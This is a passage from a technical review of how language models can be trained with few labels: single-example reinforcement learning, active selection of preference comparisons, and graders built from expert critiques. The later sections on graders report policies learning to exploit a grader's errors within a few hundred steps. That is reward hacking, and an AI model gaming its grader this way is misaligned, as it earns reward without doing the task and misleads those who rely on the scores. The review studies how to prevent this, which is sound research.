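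- Training for 20 steps with only the entropy bonus, and no reward at all, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this too was mostly formatting. Continuing for longer drove the score to zero, as the outputs became random.
- Placing the sail problem and a solution written by the model in the prompt, with no training, raised the score to 59.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the same prompt gave 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem.
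- The instruction-tuned version of the same small model, which its developer had already trained to answer questions, scored 73.4% before any of these experiments. Training it on the sail problem added only 1.2 points.

The last comparison suggests that one example brought the base model roughly to where its developer's own post-training had already taken it.

Formatting explains only part of the improvement, however. Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in each response, not just inside the box. By that measure accuracy rose from 35.8% to 74.6%, so the trained model was reaching more correct answers, not just presenting them better. The content of the training problem also mattered. When they trained the model on only the last step of the sail problem, finding the cube root of 2048, it scored 65.4%, the same as with the formatting reward. Training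 on the full problem, which also requires setting up the equation, raised the score by another seven points.

Some of the improvement on unseen problems may not depend on labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on six maths problems, one at a time and without reference answers. The reward favoured answers the model was already confident in, which were mostly wrong on these six problems. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. Two test problems are very few, but the result fits the view that such training mainly makes a model more consistent in what it already tends to do.

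### Where one example stops working

Wu and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the model already being good at the task. They trained two models on a single example per run, and separately on full datasets, then measured their accuracy on mathematics and on logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the range over three choices of example.

| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full dataset |
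|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 58.7–65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation puzzles | 27.2 | 60.4–69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8–2.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3–33.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation puzzles | 60.4 | 69.2–73.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Neither model could do much on the SynLogic puzzles at the start. Training on one example taught them almost nothing, while training on the full dataset produced large gains. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model well beyond its starting ability on a task, but here it needed many labelled problems. The best predictor Wu and colleagues found was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model with a high pass@k can already find solutions and mainly needs to find them more reliably.

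The Qwen results on mathematics may also be explained by test problems appearing in the model's pretraining data. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, against 4% for Llama. Memorised problems may therefore inflate the maths scores. But neither model could complete any of the Operation puzzles this way, and training on one example also worked on those puzzles, so the effect does not depend on memorisation.

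Even within logic puzzles, training on a single example helped only narrowly. When the model could already solve the training puzzle once in 16 attempts, it learned to solve that puzzle reliably within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. It learned nothing from a puzzle it never solved.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight randomly sampled problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved steadily for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct mastered its eight problems within 55 steps and gained only 10.8 points. The Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that they were memorising. They needed at least 512 training problems to improve meaningfully on new ones. Even the eight-problem runs relied on more than eight labels, because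 Rahman and colleagues first sampled 16 answers from each model to every candidate problem and kept only the problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times.

Theory also gives a reason to expect such a threshold. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses simple constructed tasks in which a wrong line of reasoning sometimes still leads to the right answer. Training makes the correct line of reasoning more common if the base model chooses it often enough at the start. Otherwise, training reinforces the wrong one, and the model gets stuck with it. The proof covers only these artificial tasks.

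### A few dozen examples outside mathematics

Satellite images are expensive to label because describing subtle differences in them often takes an expert. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1 to 128 randomly chosen images and compared it with the same model trained on 2,000. A program checked answers to questions against a reference and scored object locations by how well the predicted box overlapped the true one. The table shows average scores in percent for the runs that mixed all three tasks.

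| Labelled images | Classifying scenes | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 33.1 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 55.3 | 61.9 | 29.9 |
| 32 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 39.2 |
| 128 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| 2,000 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 61.8 |

Eight images were enough for most of the improvement in answering questions, where the replies are short and the model may mainly have needed to learn what kind of reply to give. Performance at locating objects, the hardest of the three tasks, kept improving as the number of labels grew. The model trained on 2,000 images beat the one trained on 128 on all three tasks, although Köksal and Alatan describe 128 examples as matching or exceeding training on thousands. The 128-example model did better on a separate test of general knowledge about satellite imagery, scoring 60.0% against 55.8%. As in the maths experiments, the reported scores come from the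 saved copy of each model that did best on the tests.

Training on one image gave erratic results. One scene-classification example cut the model's accuracy on the dataset that example came from, from 42.8% to 21.1%. One object-locating example made the model slightly worse at locating objects but raised its classification score to 76.8%, higher than the model trained on 2,000 images. A single picture with a box drawn on it cannot teach a model to tell a harbour from an airport, so the model probably had the classification skill already, and training changed how readily it used that skill. With two to eight examples, Köksal and Alatan no longer saw the overfitting that a single example caused.

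The example can also be designed instead of found. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote problems that combine several sciences, and another model selected those that required the most mathematical skills. The chosen problem was to calculate how many photons of violet light would supply enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Training Qwen2.5-7B on it raised the average score over subjects from mathematics to biology from 6.4% to 30.8%, compared with 25.0% after training on 1,389 selected maths problems.

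The comparison somewhat favours the designed example, because the larger set contained only mathematics. On maths questions the two were nearly equal, at 38.3% and 38.0%. An ordinary prealgebra problem also reached an average of 29.2%, only 1.6 points below the designed example. The model again had much of the skill before training. Without any training, adding one worked algebra problem to the prompt raised its biology score from 5.1% to 38.7%.

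Li and colleagues took the label for the DNA problem from several strong models rather than from a person. The models agreed on two photons. By the constants given in the problem, two photons supply 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required, so the strict answer is three. The sail problem's reference answer was also slightly off. These cases suggest that a label can be useful here without being exactly right, as long as the model's better attempts tend to match it.

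### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

If training mostly brings out existing skills, the trained model should differ from the base model in only a few places, as research on sparse policy selection had found. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which changes matter, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained on a large set of maths problems. Training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition.

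They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. The later substitutions were harder to imitate with a fixed phrase. Inserting "Wait" at places where the trained model often paused cut accuracy to 4.5%, less than half the base model's score. The trained model's advantage came from choosing the right word for the context.

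Zhang and colleagues also gave each model 256 attempts per problem. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Training had made correct solutions much more likely on the first attempt, but it had not increased how many problems the model could eventually solve. This is good evidence that training brought out a skill the model already had, though it is not conclusive, because a model can reach a correct final answer by a lucky guess in 256 attempts. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices had some value that its own results did not show.

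In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model to find a target in crowded scenes. Its success rate on scenes denser than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, a large improvement to a skill the model already partly had. The gain almost disappeared when they replaced the training images with blank grey ones. It shrank by nearly two-thirds when they kept the same images and reward but added a caption that gave away the answer. Standard vision benchmarks can miss this difference because scores on them rise even when training includes no visual information.

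Whether training can bring out a skill or must teach it depends on how often the base model already succeeds, which a team can estimate by sampling some attempts before it pays for more labels. If the model succeeds occasionally and a program can check the result, a handful of examples may be enough. If it never succeeds, it must first acquire the skill another way. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) proposes mixing a few demonstrations into training and reducing their weight over time. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics and then trained it to imitate written-out reasoning. After that it could learn from eight problems, which it had failed to do before. Imitating only the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not work.

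## Choosing which outputs to ask people about

On tasks without an automatic check, a team that can collect only a few labels has to decide which outputs people should label. Active learning means choosing the items whose labels will be most informative.

In simulations, active learning has typically cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to six, and by a factor of ten in one case where it was combined with more frequent training. These savings come from experiments with thousands of labels, and in some tests choosing comparisons at random worked just as well. Active learning is least dependable with tens of labels, because it relies on an estimate of how uncertain the learner's predictions are, and that estimate improves only with more labels.

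### Two responses and one answer

Theorists call this kind of problem a contextual dueling bandit. The ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, is to find the best-paying machine by choosing which one to play next. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Each round has four steps:

1. A prompt arrives.
2. The learner picks two responses to it.
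3. A person chooses between them, with a probability that usually follows the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The learner updates its estimate of the reward.

The best pair to show depends on who is answering. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish between a chatbot's own users and paid annotators. Users came for a good reply, so both responses should be good. The usual measure of success is regret, the amount by which the two responses fall short of the best possible one:

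```
regret = best reward - (reward of A + reward of B) / 2
```

Showing a paid annotator a bad response does no harm, so the learner can ignore regret and pick the pair of responses whose label will most improve the final policy. This case is more relevant when labels must come from scarce experts.

### Ignorance and noise

A learner's prediction of which response a person will choose can be uncertain for two reasons. The learner may have too little data about what people want, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Or the two responses may be about equally good, so that the choice is close to a coin toss however much data the learner has, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to ask people for more labels, because those labels can reduce it.

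Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a rule that separates the two. The learner keeps many reward models that all fit the labels so far, and scores each possible question by

```
information = H(average prediction) - average of H(each model's prediction)
```

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The entropy of the average prediction shows how uncertain the answer is overall. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew which reward model was right.

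Suppose that two reward models fit the labels collected so far equally well. Both give equal scores to the two responses in one pair, the tied pair. In another pair, one model scores response A higher by 3, and the other scores response B higher by 2.

| | Tied pair | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead under each model | 0 and 0 | +3 and -2 |
| Predicted chance of A under each model | 50% and 50% | 95% and 12% |
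| Average predicted chance of A | 50% | 54% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Average entropy of the separate predictions | 1.00 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Information about which model is right | 0 bits | 0.60 bits |

A common shortcut is to ask about the pair with the closest predicted rewards, because its answer is hardest to predict. In this example, the shortcut selects the tied pair, which has an average gap of 0, over the disputed pair, which has an average gap of 0.5. Fifty answers about the tied pair would leave the two reward models exactly as plausible as before. If the person picks A in the disputed pair, that one answer raises the probability of the model that favoured A from 50% to 89%.

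*Reviving The Classics* (2025) shows how such rules behave when outputs are points on a plane and the true reward has two peaks. In each round, the software sampled 1,000 points and selected 200 comparisons. Selection by entropy mostly paired points with similar rewards, much as random selection did. D-optimal design is a classical statistical method that chooses comparisons to estimate a model's weights as precisely as possible. It balanced comparing points with similar rewards and exploring the whole plane.

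### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, combined a rule of this kind with continuous training of both the reward model and the policy. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, the reward model makes 100 separate predictions of how likely a rater is to choose one over the other.
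3. The software selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, and a rater chooses between the two responses.
4. The 64 choices update the reward model.
5. The new reward model updates the policy, which then writes the responses for the next batch.

The variance in step 3 is a simple measure of ignorance. In the toy example, the two models' predictions have a variance of 0 for the tied pair and 0.17 for the disputed pair.

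Training 100 separate reward models would take a lot of compute, so the predictions come from 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training pulls the heads' predictions together on outputs like those that raters have judged. On other outputs, the random networks keep the predictions apart, so disagreement shows where the labels provide little information. Ensembles like this can also be used to penalise uncertain outputs during policy training, but this one is used only to choose which outputs to ask raters about. A separate head supplies the reward that trains the policy.

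The policy update compares each response Y with another response Y' to the same prompt:

```
signal = P(Y chosen over Y') - 0.5 + nudge
```

A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, the signals without a nudge are +0.2 for that response and -0.2 for the other. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and -0.15.

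Without this small "affirmative nudge", the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or training more slowly also avoided the worst of the decline, but produced a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the effect but do not explain it. A plausible explanation is that making a weak response less likely shifts probability to everything else the policy could write, including text far worse than anything it has sampled. The nudge favours responses that the policy already produces.

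About three-quarters of the pairs in each policy update have no human label and are judged only by the reward model. For each labelled prompt, the algorithm adds a pair made up of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It also adds two such pairs for each of 64 other prompts that no rater sees.

### What the tenfold saving measures

Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on choices from simulated raters. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. With fewer than 20,000 of these choices, the new method matched the performance of conventional training on 200,000.

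The experiment compared four versions of the training process.

| Version | Policy that writes the responses | When training happens | How the software selects a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | After all the labels are in | At random |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 choices | At random from sixteen responses |
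| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 choices | Highest variance among sixteen responses |

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed version with the offline one, so it overstates what query choice alone achieved. Online training with random pairs, which needs no estimate of uncertainty, already did much better than offline training, and selecting pairs by variance brought a further gain. Asghari and colleagues plot the versions separately but state the saving only for both changes together. The periodic version cannot help at this scale, because each of its training periods is longer than 20,000 choices.

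The best-known figure from this work, a 1,000-fold saving, is a projection. The researchers fitted each version's win rate against the starting policy to a curve of the form

```
win rate = 1 - 0.5 × (n / a)^(-b)
```

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. The curves imply that one million choices with the new method would match one billion with offline training. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends their curve 5,000-fold. It is also very sensitive to b. Halving the share of comparisons that the policy loses takes 2^(1/b) times as many choices, which is about 1,000 times as many if b is 0.10 and about 320 times if b is 0.12.

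The tenfold saving was measured only with simulated raters. The simulator follows exactly the Bradley–Terry rule that the reward model assumes, but people may not. The same simulator also judged the finished policies, so the experiment shows that the method learns the simulator's preferences efficiently, including any mistakes in them. At seven minutes each, 20,000 comparisons would still take people about 2,300 hours.

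### Other rules for choosing pairs

Liu and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. The learner draws a reward model at random from an ensemble of models that fit the labels, and picks the response that scores highest under it. It then picks a second response to compare with the first. If the labels come from a chatbot's users, the second response is the one that scores highest under another randomly drawn model. If they come from paid annotators, it is the one whose comparison with the first has the highest variance across the ensemble.

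On a summarisation task with simulated raters and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the annotator version needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as online training without active selection. Part of this reduction came from extra training on pairs that the ensemble labelled itself. Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that selected the most uncertain pair regardless of quality, and it produced a worse final policy than the annotator version. The most useful comparisons were therefore uncertain ones that included a promising response.

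In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by contrast, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the best selection rules chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They compared several rules, using responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models and a large language model as the judge. One of the best rules pairs the highest-rated response under one randomly drawn reward model with the lowest-rated under another. Another selects the two responses that could differ most in quality, given the reward model's uncertainty. These rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

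This seems to conflict with the information formula, because the answer is often easy to predict when one response is much better. The likely explanation is that a pair provides both information about the reward and a good and a bad example for training the policy. A clear contrast makes a better training example even when the label is unsurprising. An earlier method that Melikidze and colleagues tested uses no labels. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes that the large model's is better. It worked for direct preference optimisation (DPO) but not more generally.

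Another approach is to decide whether to ask at all. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove that a learner which asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold needs a number of questions on the order of

```
d² / Δ²
```

where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between the best response and any worse one. The bound does not grow with the number of prompts, so after enough answers the learner can stop asking. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. Their learner draws random reward models and asks only if these disagree enough about the two rollouts. It compares a rollout from the newest policy with one from the previous policy, because two rollouts from the same policy become nearly identical as training makes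 its behaviour more predictable.

When Ji and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model, they replaced the theoretical measure of uncertainty with the gap in predicted reward between the two responses. A person labels the pair if the gap is below 1.5, which means that the model gives the response it favours less than an 82% chance of being preferred. Otherwise the model trains on its own prediction, known as a pseudo-label. Choosing pairs by this gap is the closest-pair shortcut from the toy example, and it cannot distinguish a disputed pair from a tied one.

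| Method | Labels | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Closest pairs with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Closest pairs without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

The full method used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored slightly higher. Without the pseudo-labels, it did no better than ordinary DPO stopped at a similar number of labels. The improvement therefore came from training on the model's own confident predictions, and the choice of questions contributed little or nothing. All the differences were less than one point.

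### Labels in places the policy will go

A question can reveal a lot about the reward without helping to improve the policy. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated why elaborate selection rules in robotics often barely beat random choice. They trained an agent to cross a square area to a goal and recorded which movements each rule selected for comparison. The pairs with the most disagreement among reward models usually came from places that the current policy no longer visited. The answers made the reward model more accurate in those places, which did little to improve the policy.

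Their remedy was to draw questions only from the policy's most recent behaviour, which took about 20 lines of code. This improved learning on simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history, hoping to find better behaviour, but performance declined. Online training of a language model already asks only about recent behaviour, because every question is about responses the current policy has just written.

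Recent behaviour is only a rough guide to where labels are needed, since the policy will keep changing. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) works out a better guide for a simpler type of label, the numerical reward for a state. The learner has a fixed record of an agent's movements without rewards, and can obtain labels for a limited number of states. A reward model fitted to those labels predicts the missing rewards, and an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on the completed record.

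They prove that this policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded data, so labels cannot change it. The other is proportional to the reward model's uncertainty in the states that the best policy would visit. A label is therefore valuable if it reduces uncertainty in those states, but nobody knows in advance which states they are. The method, called SURE, estimates them as it goes:

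1. It trains a policy with the labels collected so far and finds the states with the highest estimated value.
2. It gives each unlabelled state a reachability score, based on how likely the policy is to get from there to those high-value states.
3. It multiplies this score by σ²/(1 + σ²), where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the state.
4. It requests a label for the state with the highest result, and repeats.

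The reachability score also gives some weight to states that are common in the record, in case the early estimates of value are wrong. The table shows the percentage of states that needed labels under each rule for the policy to reach 95% of the return it would earn if every reward were known.

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Reachability alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
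| Large maze | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 2.88 |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 7.06 |

In the mazes, choosing by uncertainty alone was only slightly better than choosing at random, because much of the reward model's uncertainty was about places far from any good route. Uncertainty was more useful for the running robot, where good behaviour is harder to find.

The small percentages still amount to many labels, since 0.15% of the large maze's 4 million recorded transitions is about 6,000. In a much smaller artificial problem with 48 states, SURE reached the 95% level with 12 labels, while random choice needed 132. This is a rare case where a dozen labels were enough to train a good policy from scratch, but the reward depended on only eight features, all known to the learner in advance, and each label was an exact number. In a similar problem with 32 states, SURE again needed 12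 labels but random choice needed only 36.

### When random choice does as well

The strongest evidence against active selection for language models comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and gave each selection method the same number of labels from AI judges. Their active rule first selects the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write. It then selects the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities.

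The active rule had no consistent advantage over random choice. With a strong reward model as the judge, the two methods produced similar win rates. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on a harmlessness task, random choice did better for all three models tested. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B, which won 85.1% of comparisons against its starting version when trained on random pairs and 66.4% when trained on actively selected pairs. Each round of selection and training also took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

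Active selection did sometimes make training more stable. When Gemma-2B trained on randomly chosen harmlessness pairs with weaker judges, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, and the three runs differed greatly. Active selection prevented almost all of this decline. The effect was much smaller or absent for most of the stronger combinations of model and judge.

These results do not rule out ensemble methods, because Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which does not measure uncertainty about the reward. A policy can have many ways to phrase an answer even when people's preferences are already known. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier rule of the same type. That rule saved many labels with a 1-billion-parameter model but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion parameters, while their ensemble-based method continued to help. A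 test of selecting which samples to send for expert feedback also produced a null result.

Other experiments favour active selection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained a model that scores each step of a solution. The model did significantly better with 256,000 actively selected examples than with the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. In *SynAct* (2026), a study of language models that carry out multi-step tasks, selecting cases by their outcomes beat selecting them at random or by entropy. The comparison covered eight settings on two benchmarks, with one complete training run per selection method in each setting.

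Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because a policy's own responses are already relevant and a well-pretrained model needs little steering. If so, selection should help more when the candidate pairs differ more in usefulness. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different quality, so a good selection rule could help a lot. A single policy's responses to one prompt may be so similar that selection makes little difference.

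### Why tens of labels are the hardest case

An ensemble measures ignorance by how much its members disagree, and before the first label this disagreement comes entirely from their random starting weights. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The untrained ensemble disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." An untrained ensemble can therefore filter out near-duplicates, probably because each member gives almost the same reward to responses that the language model represents in almost the same way. It cannot identify which of the remaining differences matter to people.

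Fifty labels do little to improve this. They measure the reward along at most fifty directions in the space of features, which is probably too few for a complicated reward even with a good pretrained model. Almost every new pair then looks uncertain, and the ensemble's ranking of the pairs depends heavily on its random starting weights.

Training in batches adds to the problem. Google DeepMind's method first updates its models after 64 choices, so a team with fifty labels would use them all on questions selected by an untrained ensemble. Updating after every answer would avoid this, but an expert would have to wait for the software between questions.

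Wrong labels also do more damage when each label counts for more. In the toy example, a choice of A in the disputed pair was eight times as likely under one reward model as under the other. If a quarter of all answers are flipped, the true ratio is only 2.3 to 1, and the information in the answer falls from 0.60 bits to 0.13. A learner that doesn't account for the flips still treats the answer as eight-to-one evidence, so it becomes confident too early and stops requesting labels for pairs it has wrong. With thousands of labels, later answers can reveal the mistake.

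Two experiments selected labels fifty at a time, which is closer to this scale, although both used more than one batch. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that its own rule consistently beat random choice. An earlier active rule did well on a Gemma model but worse than random on Llama-2. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models trained on labels selected by a new rule were better at picking the best of eight responses. The new rule beat selective sampling, another active method, by the widest margin and D-optimal design by less. The benefit at this scale therefore depends on using the right rule for the model and task.

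A team with only fifty labels has no good way to find out which rule that is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* repeated its comparison with 50 random seeds, but the team can collect its labels only once and will never see what choosing outputs at random would have produced.

With so few labels, the safest steps are those that don't require estimating uncertainty. The team can take outputs from the current policy, remove near-duplicates, spread comparisons across different kinds of prompt, and choose at random from what remains.

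## Turning a few expert judgements into an automatic grader

When a task has no automatic check, a team has to turn a few human judgements into a score for every rollout. A reward model trained only on comparisons usually needs thousands of them. But a current language model can give a short story a roughly sensible grade, so the team can start with that model as the grader and use an expert's judgements only to correct it. They can put the judgements in the grader's prompt or fine-tune the grader on them.

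Methods of this kind have used 70 to 80 human labels to produce graders that agree with people somewhat better than an unadjusted model does. It is harder to build a grader that a policy can train against for a long time. The most thorough experiments on that problem used thousands of expert judgements, and in the runs that needed the fewest, most of the judgements were used to check the grader.

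### Why written reasons carry more than a score

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, and less if the expert is inconsistent. It also doesn't show why one story got 62 and another got 70. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons have the same drawback, because they collapse all the criteria into a single choice that doesn't show what was right or wrong with either response.

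Suppose an expert gives a story a score of 62 and writes that the ending spells out its own moral. A reward model that receives only the number needs many more scored stories to work out what lowered it. A language model that is given the comment already has the concept of such an ending, and can look for the same fault in stories the expert never saw. A short comment can therefore improve grading a lot by drawing on what the model has already learned, much as training on one maths problem can improve its maths. The comment helps much less if the grader can't recognise the fault in a story.

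### A stronger model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton tested this approach on their two "fuzzy" tasks. In the story task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. In the research task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for AI safety researchers.

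The expert was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, with no human grading. Each model wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The grader that Ye and Benton adjusted was a copy of the model they were training, so it started out as a much weaker judge than the expert.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

```
gap recovered = (score after training on the grader - starting score)
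              / (score after training on the expert - starting score)
```

The expert gives all the scores in this formula. Training directly on the expert's grades raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means raising it by about 14 points for stories or 6 for plans. Ye and Benton stopped the direct training manually when the policy's outputs started to become alike, so 100% is the score at that point, not the score of the best possible policy.

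Training against the unadjusted grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Haiku was already a useful judge of experiment plans, so expert feedback could help less there.

### Adjusting the grader through its prompt

The cheapest version of the method leaves the grader's weights alone and changes its instructions. For stories, it works like this:

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores them.
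2. A strong model reads 10 of the stories, with the expert's critiques and the grader's own, and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. It repeats this until there are 20 candidate rubrics.
3. The software tries each rubric in the grader's prompt and compares the resulting scores with the expert's on 800 stories, 16 for each of 50 topics. The three best rubrics together form the new grader.
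4. The policy trains against this grader for 50 steps. The grader scores every story six times, and the average is the reward.
5. The expert scores another 100 stories. If the expert's average has held up, training continues from step 4. If it has clearly fallen, the policy has started to exploit the grader's errors, and the process returns to step 1.

Step 3 compares the grader with the expert by correlating their advantages. This tests whether they place the same stories above and below the average for each topic, which is what GRPO depends on. The correlation varied by about ±0.1 between rubrics, so writing 20 rubrics and keeping the best three improves the grader without more work from the expert.

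Four rounds of this recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories. They used about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. The policy improved little after the first new rubric. For Haiku, three rounds recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer judgements than direct training. The unadjusted grader recovered 39%, so the rubrics didn't help there.

Ye and Benton also tried putting five of the expert's complete gradings into the prompt as examples. The policy learned to exploit this grader sooner than it exploited the rubric-based one. Giving the grader different examples for each story topic worked better and recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 judgements, but it did not help with Haiku.

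Each rubric used only 10 graded stories, but choosing among the candidates took 800, and each check took another 100. A team would struggle to use fewer than 800, because Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 judgements. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed about 240 hours to make that many, even without writing detailed critiques.

Ye and Benton found that choosing which stories to critique, a form of active learning, did not produce a better-aligned grader than picking them at random. They tried selecting the stories on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two rubrics written from the same stories differed more than the selection methods' averages did. They tested only graders adjusted through prompts, with a pool of about 100 samples, so careful selection might still help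 with fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more judgements. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's entire written judgement, including the critique and the reasoning behind the score. Every few hundred training steps, the expert judged a new batch of outputs from the current policy, and the grader trained on those judgements too.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
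|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted grader | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The smallest story run began with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 at each update, so a threefold saving still left about 50,000 judgements. Starting with far fewer would probably have made the story grader worse, because fine-tuning on a small number of judgements made it agree with the expert less than it had before training. Agreement improved only with more data and repeated passes over it. For a team with tens of labels, changing the prompt is therefore safer than fine-tuning.

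The written critiques mattered a great deal. Ye and Benton trained another story grader using only the scores from the same number of judgements as the largest run. The policy learned to exploit this grader within 200 steps of every update, whereas the grader trained on full judgements remained useful over intervals of 800 steps. The score-only grader also gives its score without first writing a critique, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

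To isolate the value of the critiques, Ye and Benton also showed the grader the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own grading, and then trained it to produce that grading without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the grader also saw the expert's score. An expert could therefore write comments and leave the scoring to the grader.

Fresh judgements also helped. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen model with graders saved from different rounds. The grader that had learned only from the base model's stories did not recover the full gap, but those from the next two rounds did. All of the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the base model's stories. The later ones did better only after several hundred steps, when the policy's writing had changed.

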